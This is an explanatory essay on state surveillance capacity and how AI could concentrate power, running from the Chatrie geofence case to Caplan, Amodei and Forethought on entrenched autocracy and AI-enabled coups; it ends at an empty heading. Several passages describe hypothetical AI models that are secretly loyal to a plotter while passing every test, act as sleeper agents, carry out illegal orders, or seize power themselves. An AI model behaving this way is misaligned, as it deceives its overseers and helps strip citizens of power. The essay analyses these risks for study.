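# State surveillance capacity and the concentration of power through technology

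## What state surveillance consists of and what concentration of power means

State surveillance is a government's gathering and use of information about people to tax, protect, investigate or control them. Governments did this with tax rolls, informers and opened letters long before they had computers. Much of the information now comes from phones, cars, cameras and household devices, many of which private companies run for their own purposes, and artificial intelligence (AI) is reducing the work needed to analyze it. This has revived an old political question about whether power becomes concentrated among fewer people when a government can find out more about its population.

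*Surveillance capacity* is a state's ability to collect data on people, link it to individuals, analyse it and act on it. *Concentration of power* is a shift that leaves fewer people able to make binding decisions and fewer others able to stop or remove them. The two are easily confused, but whether growth in surveillance capacity causes power to concentrate is an empirical question, and people who have thought hard about it disagree.

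### Five steps, followed through one robbery

In state surveillance, officials collect data, link it to a person, analyse it, decide what to do about that person, and enforce the decision. The US Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) describes in unusual detail how one phone-location record went through most of these steps, from a company's server to a criminal charge.

On 20 May 2019 an armed man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000 and left on foot. The police learned from witnesses and camera footage that he had come from the corner of the church next door, apparently talking on a phone, but they could learn nothing else.

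Google had already collected the location data, without any involvement from the police. More than 500 million people worldwide had switched on Location History, a Google service that logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres, even when no one was using the phone. Google kept the logs on its own servers. In June the police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which compels a company to hand over data on phones that were inside a virtual boundary drawn around a place. The warrant covered a circle with a radius of 150 metres around the credit union, for the hour around the robbery.

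Linking and analysis then alternated. Google first supplied the tracks of 19 users without their names. Officers compared these with the known times and places of the crime and cut the list to nine. For those nine, Google supplied two hours of movements, both inside and outside the circle. Google gave names and phone numbers only after the officers had cut the list again, to three. One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and moved toward a residential area straight after it.

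The three names did not show who was guilty, so someone still had to decide whom to charge. Investigators searched Chatrie's home and found demand notes, nearly $100,000 in cash and a 9 mm pistol, Fritze (2026) reported for CNN in *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data*. A federal grand jury charged him. Enforcement followed when he pleaded guilty, keeping his right to appeal over the warrant, and went to prison for more than 11 years.

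One solved robbery is poor evidence that the method usually works, and the Supreme Court noted some uncertainty about how often it does. The case is more useful for showing that a state can be strong at one step and weak at the next. The police in Midlothian had camera footage of the robber but could not identify the person in it. In Iran the weakness came later, when the government had to make millions of people comply with the Islamic dress code. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) recounts how the government put up AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the code, and how women continued to defy it in public.

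A state can also lose a step of surveillance because of someone else's decision. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved Location History off its servers and onto users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. American police could still compare location tracks and make arrests as well as before, but they had lost this source of tracks.

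AI affects the analysis step most directly. In Midlothian, officers compared the 19 tracks themselves. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues) describes a police platform in the Chinese region of Xinjiang that merges data from cameras, Wi-Fi and checkpoints and flags people as "risky" from patterns in their behaviour. Both officers and software can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* flags an innocent person, and a *false negative* misses a real target. Faster software does not by itself reduce either kind of error or increase the number of officers who can follow up in person, so how much faster analysis matters depends on how well the other four steps work.

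### Kinds of collection

*Targeted* collection starts from a suspect. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), an earlier Supreme Court case, police investigating a string of shop robberies already suspected Timothy Carpenter when they ordered his phone company to hand over a week of his records. *Bulk* collection gathers data on many people without first suspecting each of them. The Midlothian warrant was small-scale bulk collection, since it covered 19 people and the police had no prior reason to suspect any of them. Chatrie's lawyers pointed out that the government could as easily draw its circle around a church or a political rally.

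The phone company's records on Carpenter were *metadata*, which is data about a communication, such as who contacted whom, when and where, without its content. A phone produces such a record each time it connects to a mast. Google's log falls slightly outside this definition because it ran even when nobody was communicating. It was also much more detailed. According to the Supreme Court, it averaged 720 location points a day, compared with 101 in Carpenter's older records, which placed him only within an area of between one-eighth of a square mile and four square miles.

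Such data can be harmful even though it contains nobody's words. Macdonald (2026), in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail*, lists what a location trail can reveal: a person's home and workplace, the clinics and houses of worship they visit, and which friends' phones were moving alongside theirs.

Governments can also buy *commercially available information*, which is personal data, such as location and browsing records, that anyone can buy from brokers. Daily Sabah's *US military disables advertising IDs amid troop tracking concerns* (2026) explains that a phone carries an advertising identifier, a unique code that lets companies track the device across apps and locate it. Brokers pool this data and sell it. Several branches of the US military have switched the identifiers off, following reports that an adversary had used commercially available location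 data to target American forces in the Middle East. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US spy agencies, had already identified both those agencies and foreign adversaries as buyers in its *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024).

The official American definition is a little wider than the one above. In the Intelligence Community's *Commercially Available Information*, the term also covers data that companies voluntarily provide for the government's exclusive use. It excludes whatever the government obtains by compulsion, for example through a court order. That boundary matters because *Chatrie* concerned data that police had forced a company to surrender, and no purchase was involved. The justices held, six to three, that police carry out a constitutional "search" when they demand location records from a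 company, so they generally need a warrant. They left a lower court to decide whether the warrant in this case was adequate.

It is hard for outsiders to tell how much data American police forces and agencies buy. In *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, Sherman (2026) wants Congress to make federal law enforcement disclose what data it buys and how it uses that data. In *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, Patel (2026) argues that the Pentagon is now able to watch Americans, should it choose to, because it has access to commercial large language models (AI systems trained on text that can read, summarise and reason about documents).

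### Legibility and the panopticon

State surveillance is older than the devices now used for it. The political scientist James Scott argued that rulers can act only on what they can know about, and that to know a large society from a distance they have to simplify it. He called the result *legibility*. Scott's lead essay in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* opens with a road in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, because it takes them to Guilford, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Both names work for locals, but they are useless to an ambulance dispatcher because several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road. The state therefore labels it Route 77 on its maps.

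According to Scott, most Europeans had no fixed family name until at least the fourteenth century. When Florence took a census of people and wealth in 1427, about a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in the secondary towns and only a tenth in the countryside. Surnames were thus rarer roughly where the government's presence was weaker. A surname lets an official who has never visited a village link a tax record to one particular man in it. Scott treated surnames as the first in a series of identification methods that later included identity cards, fingerprints and DNA typing.

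Sceptics about AI surveillance have taken up one problem with simplification, which is that people respond to being measured and make the measure less accurate. French officials once taxed houses by the number of their doors and windows, which was a good quick measure of size until peasants began to build with as few openings as possible. Scott was neutral about the uses of legibility. A state needs a map of its population to pay disability benefits and also to watch political enemies. In *Seeing Like a State*, the book behind the essay, he discussed the Dutch records that helped the German occupiers deport Jews, and observed that the same capacity could in principle have been used to feed them.

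Surveillance can also change the behaviour of people nobody is watching. In the eighteenth century, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed a round prison, the *panopticon*, in which a single guard could observe any inmate. The guard could not watch everyone at once, but inmates would behave as though they were being watched because they might be. Anastasopoulos and Lian apply this to AI, arguing that a government whose citizens believe its systems see everything gets obedience well beyond what it can actually monitor. In terms of the five steps, fear replaces enforcement. This also makes a government's real capacity hard to judge from its citizens' behaviour, because a quiet population may be closely watched or may only believe that it is.

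### Knowing much and ruling without limit

Much of the argument about surveillance and power depends on a distinction the sociologist Michael Mann drew between two meanings of state power in *The autonomous power of the state* (1984). *Despotic power* is the range of things that rulers can do without routine negotiation with the rest of society, or, more loosely, without its consent. *Infrastructural power* is the state's ability to reach into daily life and carry out its decisions across its whole territory. Surveillance capacity is a form of infrastructural power. Since a state can have much or little of each kind of power, Mann identified four types of state.

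| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European states | Bureaucratic: present-day capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: Rome, ancient Egypt, Persia | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

A state can have concentrated power without much surveillance capacity. In principle, a Chinese emperor owned all of China and could do as he liked with anyone in it, but in practice he knew little about most of his subjects and had difficulty reaching anyone out of his sight. The government of a modern democracy has far more surveillance capacity. It can tax wages before workers receive them, which no state could do before about 1850, call up a mass of information on almost any resident, and enforce its will nearly anywhere within the day. But its power is less concentrated, because its leaders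 face elections and courts and cannot simply kill a rival or take his house.

Mann also thought that infrastructural power has grown over the long run, while despotic power has risen and fallen in every period without any general trend. If he is right, this counts against the idea that states which know more slide steadily into tyranny. But the claim rests on broad historical judgement. Mann set aside the problem of measuring despotic power, and he was writing in 1984, before most of the data discussed here existed. He also conceded that the further a state reaches, the more likely it is to act despotically towards individuals and weak minorities, even where it has little power over dominant groups. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018) goes further, warning that infrastructural power can be used for despotic ends, especially in wartime. A new government also inherits its predecessor's files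 and cameras, and it may feel less bound by law.

Power can be concentrated without lasting. *Entrenchment* means that rulers have become very hard to remove by election, revolt, coup or outside pressure. A general who seizes the capital has concentrated power, but he is not entrenched if another general can soon take it from him.

### Where the views part

Some writers fear that AI surveillance could let an oppressive government find and break up all opposition so early that its rule becomes permanent. Others think a small group or a company is the greater danger, because it could use the same tools to take power without the cooperation of many people. Sceptics such as Anastasopoulos and Lian answer that prediction errors and the need for human labour keep surveillance far short of total control. Still others argue that some technologies may become so destructive that only more monitoring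 can prevent a catastrophe.

One disagreement is over how much governments collect, much of which is secret. Another is over whether AI can replace the human analysts whom every earlier surveillance system needed in large numbers. The fear that a small group could concentrate power depends heavily on this second question, because analysts who are no longer needed can't obstruct the system by refusing to work. The fear of permanent rule depends more on whether surveillance keeps rulers in power or just tends to be found where they are already secure. The last disagreement, which matters most for anyone who wants more monitoring for safety, is over whether laws, courts and companies' refusals can hold a surveillance system to the purpose for which a government built it.

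## The view that AI surveillance could make oppressive rule permanent

The most oppressive governments of the twentieth century mostly fell or became milder within a few decades. Some writers think this record is falsely reassuring, because those governments ended through accidents or human weaknesses that technology could remove. They fear that rulers could then stay in power for centuries, with nobody able to dislodge them. In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), Grey and Segerie argue that the duration of such rule matters as well as its cruelty. The abolition of slavery and votes for women both required people to shift an existing structure of power, and permanently entrenched rulers could prevent such changes.

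### How totalitarian governments have ended

The economist Bryan Caplan set out the historical case in *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He uses "totalitarian" for governments such as Stalin's, Hitler's and Mao's, which tried to remake human nature and therefore sought control of the economy, the army, the news and people's beliefs. He borrows from George Orwell's *1984* a list of four ways a ruling group can fall: foreigners conquer it, the masses revolt against its misrule, a discontented middle group grows strong, or the rulers lose the will to govern.

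Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years before the Allies conquered it. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and Caplan thinks a less aggressive foreign policy would have kept him in office for life. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, but milder leaders followed them. Nikita Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin had and released most of the slave labourers. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took over in 1985, began moderate reforms that escalated, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. In China, Deng Xiaoping privatised farming in all but name after Mao's death in 1976, and the country became an ordinary dictatorship.

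Caplan attributes the Soviet and Chinese changes mainly to a loss of faith among senior officials. They could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and the next leader came from among those officials. A government could cut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it would then learn little from abroad and might fall so far behind that foreign armies could remove it at little risk. A totalitarian government escapes this dilemma only if no free country remains, so Caplan's worst case is a totalitarian world government.

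Caplan discusses technology mostly as a way for rulers to control succession. Brain scans could expose party members with secret doubts, genetic testing could keep independent-minded people out of the party, and life extension could spare a dictator from needing a successor. He expected better surveillance to matter much less. It would make dissidents easier to find, but Soviet leaders after Stalin had kept the country in fear by jailing only a few thousand of them a year, and the real threat came from quiet sceptics inside the party. Anyone who cites Caplan on the danger of AI surveillance therefore has to explain what AI would add to a camera in every living room.

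Bryan Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. He conceded that the figure involved guesswork. There is also little historical evidence behind it, since the collapses across the Soviet bloc were so closely linked that he counts them as basically one case.

### What Amodei thinks AI would change

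Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) is about what he calls "powerful AI", a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it might be only one or two years away, or considerably further, and he described the essay's dangers as possible without claiming they were likely.

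Amodei argues that today's autocracies can be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will allow, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. An autocracy that ran on AI would not have those limits. Powerful AI could probably also break into any computer system in the world, then read and make sense of all electronic communications, and of spoken conversations too if a government could plant or take over enough recording devices. From these it could list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who had never said so, and the government could stamp out pockets of disloyalty before they grew. Amodei also worries about fully autonomous weapons, propaganda that an AI system tailors to one person over years, and AI advice on strategy.

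Amodei's most concrete example comes from the United States. He thinks the Constitution would probably let the government record every conversation in public, such as on street corners. Until recently nobody could have sorted through so much material. If a million people each talked in public for an hour a day, the government would need 125,000 listeners working eight-hour shifts to hear everything once. AI could transcribe the recordings, interpret them and combine them into a picture of the loyalties of most citizens. People would then lose the protection that a shortage of listeners used to give them, even though the law had not changed. The *Chatrie* ruling does not settle whether Amodei is right about the law, because it concerned records that police demanded from a company, and here the government would do the recording itself. He wants stronger civil-liberties legislation, perhaps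 even a constitutional amendment, and he considers domestic mass surveillance entirely illegitimate.

Amodei ranks the actors who might misuse these tools. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, because China has an autocratic government, a working high-tech surveillance state and AI second only to America's. Democracies with strong AI come second. Their safeguards normally keep soldiers and spies from turning on the public, but tools that need few operators could get around those safeguards. He worries less about undemocratic countries that only host large data centres, though their governments could seize the centres. AI companies come last, because they have models and expertise but lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

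Amodei admits that the last entry is awkward for the head of an AI company to write, but his position gives him an interest in the rest of the essay too. Anthropic has a US defence contract worth up to $200 million, and Claude runs on classified networks through partners such as the data-analysis firm Palantir, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. Amodei recommends supplying AI to democratic governments and denying China advanced chips, which would bring Anthropic customers and hold back its Chinese competitors. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and Donald Trump's adviser David Sacks accuse the company of spreading fear to influence regulation, which Amodei denies. These interests don't make his reasoning wrong, but they are a reason to want outside evidence on how soon powerful AI will arrive, because his forecast rests partly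 on what he has seen inside his own company.

### The argument, premise by premise

Caplan's history and Amodei's forecast combine into an argument with four premises and a conclusion.

1. Autocratic rulers depend on many people to watch, judge and punish the population, and those people sometimes refuse.
2. AI can do this work instead, and will obey.
3. With AI surveillance, rulers can find opponents before they organise.
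4. No outside rival will remove the rulers, or undermine them by showing that people elsewhere live better.
5. Oppressive rule could therefore last indefinitely.

Historians can test the first premise on existing records. The second and third are only partly true today. Police software in Xinjiang already flags people as "risky", which is part of an analyst's job. But running a whole security service without people, or finding those who hide their opinions, would require the more capable AI that Amodei describes. The fourth is false now, because free and well-armed countries exist. It could become true if one autocracy gained a decisive lead in AI, or if the number of independent states fell sharply.

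*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the danger seriously but ranks it somewhat below the most urgent problems, because several unlikely steps would have to occur. If the four premises were independent and each had an even chance of coming true, all four would hold only about 6 per cent of the time. They are probably not independent. AI that could replace a security service might also give its owner a military lead, which would raise the combined chance.

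### Whether AI can replace the people who carry out orders

The first premise does not fit history well. Stalin and Mao starved millions of people while their rule was very secure. If scruples in the lower ranks did not stop them, a tyrant would seem to gain little by replacing those ranks with machines. Caplan thinks the scruples that mattered were those of the leaders. Caplan (2010) wrote that Stalin, in Gorbachev's position, would have murdered a few million people and kept power.

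The two accounts are compatible if a leader's willingness to order a massacre depends partly on whether he expects soldiers to obey. AI enforcers would then matter most in a crisis, when a human army might refuse to fire.

A practical objection to the second premise is that a government that can read everyone's messages must still arrest the people it identifies. Iran's cameras could detect women who broke the dress code, but women kept breaking it. Prediction errors make the problem worse by sending officers after innocent people. Amodei imagines enforcement by millions of armed drones that could follow every citizen around, though he concedes that such weapons do not exist yet.

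The AI systems might also disobey. Amodei argues in the same essay that they are unpredictable and hard to control, which would make them risky for a dictator to rely on. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study of whether advanced AI could fix a society's values in place, accepts that nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably pursue a chosen goal, but argues that a solution is probably possible with enough time and effort. A ruler could test an AI system in many simulated emergencies, perhaps read its reasoning directly, and reset it to an earlier state, none of which he can do with a general. If the problem stays unsolved while AI grows more capable, Forethought expects that AI systems with aims of their own could end up in charge, which would not rescue the population.

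### Whether surveillance would find the opponents who matter

Caplan's doubt about surveillance is also the best objection to the third premise. Totalitarian governments could already deal with ordinary dissidents, but the officials who later dismantled the system had risen through it by appearing loyal. Amodei's prediction would answer this objection if it came true, because an AI system that could infer unexpressed disagreement could do what Caplan thought a government might need brain scans to do.

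This is also the part of the argument with the least evidence. An ambitious official leaves few traces of doubt, and he may not yet have any doubts when the party promotes him. Caplan calls Gorbachev's full intentions unclear even with hindsight. People who know that software reads their messages may also write less in them, much as French peasants built houses with fewer windows to avoid a tax. The data could therefore get worse as surveillance spreads.

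New technology has also helped opponents of oppressive rule. Fax machines and photocopiers let people behind the Iron Curtain learn about the outside world and organise resistance. Caplan acknowledges this but thinks the effect of future technology is hard to predict from the past. Amodei replies more specifically that ordinary people would have no powerful AI of their own to defend themselves. His argument depends on who can obtain the best models, and it would be less persuasive in a country where many people could run comparable systems privately.

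### Whether outside rivals would survive and intervene

Nuclear weapons are one reason to expect free countries to survive. A state that faced conquest by AI-controlled drones could threaten a nuclear response. Amodei is not sure this would work. Powerful AI might find and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. An attacker might also bet that no government would start a nuclear war over drones. And if a country fell through surveillance and propaganda alone, there might never be a clear moment to respond. He accepts that deterrence may hold but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it. Nuclear weapons also protect dictatorships that have them, since they make it dangerous for outsiders to remove the government.

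Countries could also develop countermeasures, such as defensive drones and better cybersecurity. Amodei replies that these would work only with AI as powerful as the attacker's, so the outcome would depend on the balance of power in AI. He fears that one side could gain a permanent lead, because each generation of AI can help build the next and that lead may keep growing. Caplan had considered a similar scenario from a 2006 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a breakthrough in nanotechnology or AI lets one country subjugate the rest. Caplan found it highly implausible, because modern communications would spread the breakthrough before the first country could use it to reorder world politics. His short reply did not address AI that speeds up its own development, which is Amodei's reason for thinking that a lead could grow faster than rivals can copy the leader's advances.

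An even balance of power would still not free anyone inside the autocracies. Both writers point to the three warring empires in *1984*, which cannot conquer one another but each repress their own people. Caplan thinks this arrangement lasts only if every state is totalitarian, because a country that liberalised would make the others look bad. His 5 per cent estimate falls to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not decrease over the next thousand years, and rises to 25 per cent if only one country is left. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy shares his reasoning but puts the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two at far less than half, even with a world government in place.

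Amodei needs only a weaker version of the fourth premise, because he thinks AI could make an autocracy very hard to overthrow even while strong rivals exist. AI enforcers would not lose faith in the regime on learning that people abroad were richer. Its human leaders still might, and in Caplan's history it was leaders who changed course.

### Whether the rulers would bring themselves down

Caplan rejects the idea that economic failure ended the Soviet or Maoist systems, noting that reform began when conditions were comparatively good. Poverty weakened these systems through comparison with other countries. In his lecture notes, Caplan adds that dictators have a reason to stifle growth, because it brings contact with the outside world. AI could weaken this trade-off between growth and isolation. Amodei has suggested that powerful AI might produce economic growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year.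 A closed country that obtained even part of this could keep up with its rivals without exposing its officials to them.

Caplan considers succession the key to how long totalitarian rule lasts. For dictatorships in general, a ruler's death is less dangerous to the regime than his examples suggest. The political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. According to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*, the regime survived through the following year in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent after other kinds of exit, such as coups and civil wars. Frantz said in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) that the figure is still about 80 per cent where power is concentrated in one person.

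These figures contradict Caplan less directly than they seem to. They count China's regime as surviving Mao because the Communist Party stayed in power, whereas Caplan counts the same change as the end of totalitarian rule. Dictatorship often outlives the dictator, but the most extreme repression has been harder to pass on. Caplan suggests in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* that this is because revolutions select for bloodthirsty true believers, and the prospects for change are poor until that founding generation has died. North Korea's rulers have tried to solve the succession problem by keeping power in the family. One of Caplan's readers objected that a son may not inherit his father's capacity for brutality.

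Forethought says that AI could remove the need for a like-minded heir. An institution could store its founders' values in AI systems, keep copies in many places, and start a fresh copy whenever it faced a difficult decision. Oppressive rule would then be less likely to end through a successor who did not share the founders' values, which was the most important way out in Caplan's history. Forethought claims that advanced AI would make this feasible, but does not say that anyone is likely to do it.

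Splits within the elite could still threaten a ruler. Caplan notes that in almost all dictatorships people other than the ruler have some say, and that a ruler who ignores them risks a coup. Frantz told Meduza that one-man rule can be unstable in its early years, before the leader has purged his rivals. AI surveillance would help him watch those rivals, and automated weapons would mean he needed fewer people's cooperation. But the few he still needed would be more dangerous to him, because anyone who controlled the surveillance system and the weapons could turn them on him.

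## The view that the main danger is a small group or a company

A surveillance system that needs only a few operators would be dangerous in a democracy too, because those few could use it to take power. Some writers therefore think the main danger is a person or small group rather than the state as a whole. They worry about a handful of officers, the executives of an AI company, or a president acting against the rest of his government. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this case in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025).

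More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with very little force. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. They succeeded because the rest of the army did not step in. In an established democracy, a plotter would struggle to find even a small force and could not count on everyone else to stand aside. Davidson and his co-authors think AI could solve both problems. They mean systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots in place of soldiers. In April 2025 they described such systems as far beyond anything available, but plausible within five or ten years.

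### How a few people could do without supporters

An organisation that replaces its staff with AI has to decide whose orders the AI will follow when those orders conflict with the law. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority, so the robots would carry out illegal orders in some situations. Human soldiers sometimes refuse such orders. Several South Korean commanders did so during the constitutional crisis of 2024, and Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* credits them with probably preventing a worse outcome.

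A plotter could also hide the AI's loyalty. A chief executive who had replaced his engineers with obedient AI systems could order them to train the next model to serve him secretly while behaving properly in every test. That model would help design its successors and pass the loyalty on, until one of them controlled weapons. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. In 2025 this kind of deception was still crude and easy to discover, and planting it in a major model would have required a lot of technical work without colleagues noticing. A coup would also require much more than a hidden trigger that sets off one fixed behaviour, because the AI would have to keep serving the plotter in situations he had not foreseen.

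A few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves, perhaps on security grounds. The average American works about 1,800 hours a year, while a copy of an AI system could work all 8,760. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a leading company could afford to run millions or billions of copies. Someone with exclusive access could use the copies to find flaws in military software or loopholes in the constitution, while their opponents relied on human staff and weaker AI.

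### What surveillance adds

A leader who plans to defy the constitution needs to know who would obey him, and he cannot ask without revealing his plan. Officials who disapprove have good reason to hide it until the order comes. A model given years of their messages might rank them by how likely they were to obey. The leader could then move the officials he doubted out of a few crucial posts, such as command of the troops in the capital, and make each transfer look routine. If ten or sixty soldiers are enough, he needs to judge only a few people correctly.

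He would also want to find anyone organising against him. He can easily replace one official who resigns, but may have to back down if fifty resign on the same day. Metadata could show that lawyers in several ministries, who had never been in touch, had started calling one another. He could then dismiss the organiser before the others learned how many colleagues agreed with them.

Legislators, judges and journalists are harder for a leader to deal with, because he can't just transfer them. But through surveillance he might learn which legislators were wavering before an impeachment vote, which judge was in debt, or which official was talking to a reporter. Surveillance could also help him use existing laws against his opponents. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. With cheap AI labour, a leader could have every opposition legislator's tax returns checked for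 small errors and prosecute only his opponents for them.

Some governments already seem to aim surveillance at their opponents. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) cites maps showing that cameras cluster where opposition parties organise rather than where ordinary crime is highest. Parties often organise in busy city centres, where cameras would be common anyway, so the pattern alone doesn't prove political intent.

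Coup plotters often win by convincing everyone else that they have already won. Someone with access to military communications could send false reports of success, then read the replies to see which units did not believe them.

### A president who can read every staff message

Suppose the president of a democracy wants the tax authority to investigate only his opponents. The executive branch has 200,000 staff who each write 40 work messages a day, and he has a model that reads all eight million. Without the model, he would need about 16,700 people working eight-hour shifts to read the messages at one minute each, and he could hardly trust that many people to keep quiet.

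The president learns from the model that the head of the tax authority has asked a lawyer whether she may refuse, and that one of her deputies would probably obey. He makes her an ambassador and gives the deputy her job. He does this without informers or a circle of old friends to tell him whom to trust.

He still needs the deputy, though, as well as inspectors to open the files, prosecutors to bring charges, judges to convict and police to make arrests. Any of them can refuse, work slowly, or meet a journalist without leaving a message for the model to read. He also depends on the administrators who connect the model to the government's mail servers, and they have become more important than before because they know what he is doing and could cut off his access. His position changes as AI takes over more of the work:

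| Whose cooperation he needs | AI only reads messages | Loyal AI also does office work | Loyal AI also controls armed robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informers and message readers | No | No | No |
| Tax inspectors and prosecutors | Yes | Mostly no | No |
| Judges | Yes | Yes | Only if he obeys their rulings |
| Police and soldiers | Yes | Yes | No |
| People able to alter or switch off the AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

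The reading model alone could have mattered in some past crises. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, and the third official in line carried out the order. The refusals caused a public outcry, and Nixon resigned within a year. If he had known months earlier that both men would refuse, he could have replaced them quietly.

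### Companies that profit from behavioural data

The Harvard Business School professor Shoshana Zuboff thinks private companies have already taken power from the public without military force. She calls their business *surveillance capitalism*. In its early years, Google matched advertisements only to what a person was searching for, and used its records of clicks, search patterns and location to improve the service. Zuboff dates the change to 2003, when Google filed a patent for using such records to target advertising, according to The Nation's *At the Frontiers of Surveillance Capitalism*. She calls data beyond what a company needs to improve its product *behavioural surplus*. Companies use this surplus to predict what people will do and sell the predictions, which gives them a reason to collect more data and to steer people towards the predicted behaviour.

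Zuboff (2020), in *The Definite Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, describes the result as a "coup from above" that overthrows the people's sovereignty. Zuboff (2022), in *Surveillance capitalism or democracy*, argues that a society cannot keep both surveillance capitalism and democracy, so one will eventually absorb the other's functions. She wants new public institutions, charters of rights and laws written for digital life.

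"Coup" is a metaphor here, since nobody has lost office. A company that predicts what people will buy has influence over them, but it cannot jail them or raise their taxes. Zuboff also relies heavily on companies' own accounts, and companies that sell advertising have an incentive to exaggerate how well they can predict people.

Zuboff's argument is more convincing about who controls surveillance capacity. Google created and ended police access to Location History, and no legislature voted on either decision. Governments can also buy commercial data, so an advertising business can add to what a state knows. But focusing criticism on companies makes it easy to overlook the state's own part in this. Lucas points out in *The Surveillance Business* that Barack Obama approved of Zuboff's book, though as president he had overseen a major expansion of mass surveillance by the National Security Agency.

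### States that need their citizens less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. They argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they need citizens to pay taxes, staff the offices, serve in the army and mostly obey the law without being forced to. States that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. The paper argues that autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan helped bring about democracy two generations later by investing in education.

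Governments that rely on oil revenue, known as *rentier states*, need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less. AI could put many more governments in this position. If AI did most of the work, taxes would come mainly from the profits it generated, and AI could also replace officials and soldiers. Each step might look sensible at the time, because it could make services cheaper and officials less corrupt, and because a country that held back might fall behind its rivals.

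Surveillance would then weaken the leverage citizens have left, the threat of unrest. A strike has little force against a government that does not need the strikers' work, and a government that could predict protests might break them up before they grew. Such a government would have less reason to make concessions and less to lose by taking rights away. Forethought makes the same comparison with oil revenue, because a government that does not need its citizens' taxes is also easier for a leader to seize.

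Kulveit and colleagues do not expect the leaders to be safe from losing power either. Politicians might rely on AI advice and AI-drafted laws that they could no longer check. Power would pass from citizens to a smaller group, and humans might then lose it entirely.

Oil states are evidence for part of this argument, but oil does not always have that effect. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. Voters who noticed what was happening might use their remaining power to interrupt it. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that companies would spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion, so resistance would get harder as it became more necessary. They also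 concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Whether a small group could succeed

An AI company has no army, and few people would accept its chief executive as their ruler. Amodei ranks companies last among the actors he fears for similar reasons. Forethought answers that a company could take control of the state's weapons, either by supplying AI that is secretly loyal to it or by hacking. If one company's AI had designed most of the military's systems, those systems might share flaws.

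A company could also build its own force. Forethought imagines a company that has automated its factories and that the government is trying to break up. The chief executive orders his robots to make thousands of small drones, which neutralise key officials and patrol the capital. Antitrust cases often take years, so the government might act too late. But this scenario requires an enormous robot workforce that obeys one man, and the other routes work only after the military has widely adopted autonomous weapons. A head of state has a much easier start because he often already commands the army and can give a respectable reason for wanting its AI to follow his orders.

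Competition between AI companies should make it harder for any one of them to dominate. Forethought agrees that a single leading project would be more dangerous, but shares Amodei's worry that a lead in AI could keep growing. Competition also gives little protection against a president who buys AI from an ordinary supplier and has it follow his orders even when they break the law. Competing companies would help only if legislators, courts and other opponents could use these companies' systems too.

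Conspiracies that involve many people tend to leak. Today nobody could secretly raise a private army, because it would take many workers a long time and some of them would talk. AI workers might keep the secret. But they may also leave better evidence than human conspirators do, because current systems write out much of their reasoning and create records automatically. Plotters who relied on AI would therefore stay hidden only if they also controlled those records.

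Disobedient AI is as much a risk for a plotter as for a dictator. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that someone who seizes power with AI can't easily use other people to keep the AI in check. Forethought accepts that the AI could take power for itself after a coup, but this risk would deter only a plotter who suspected it.

### Safeguards against a small group

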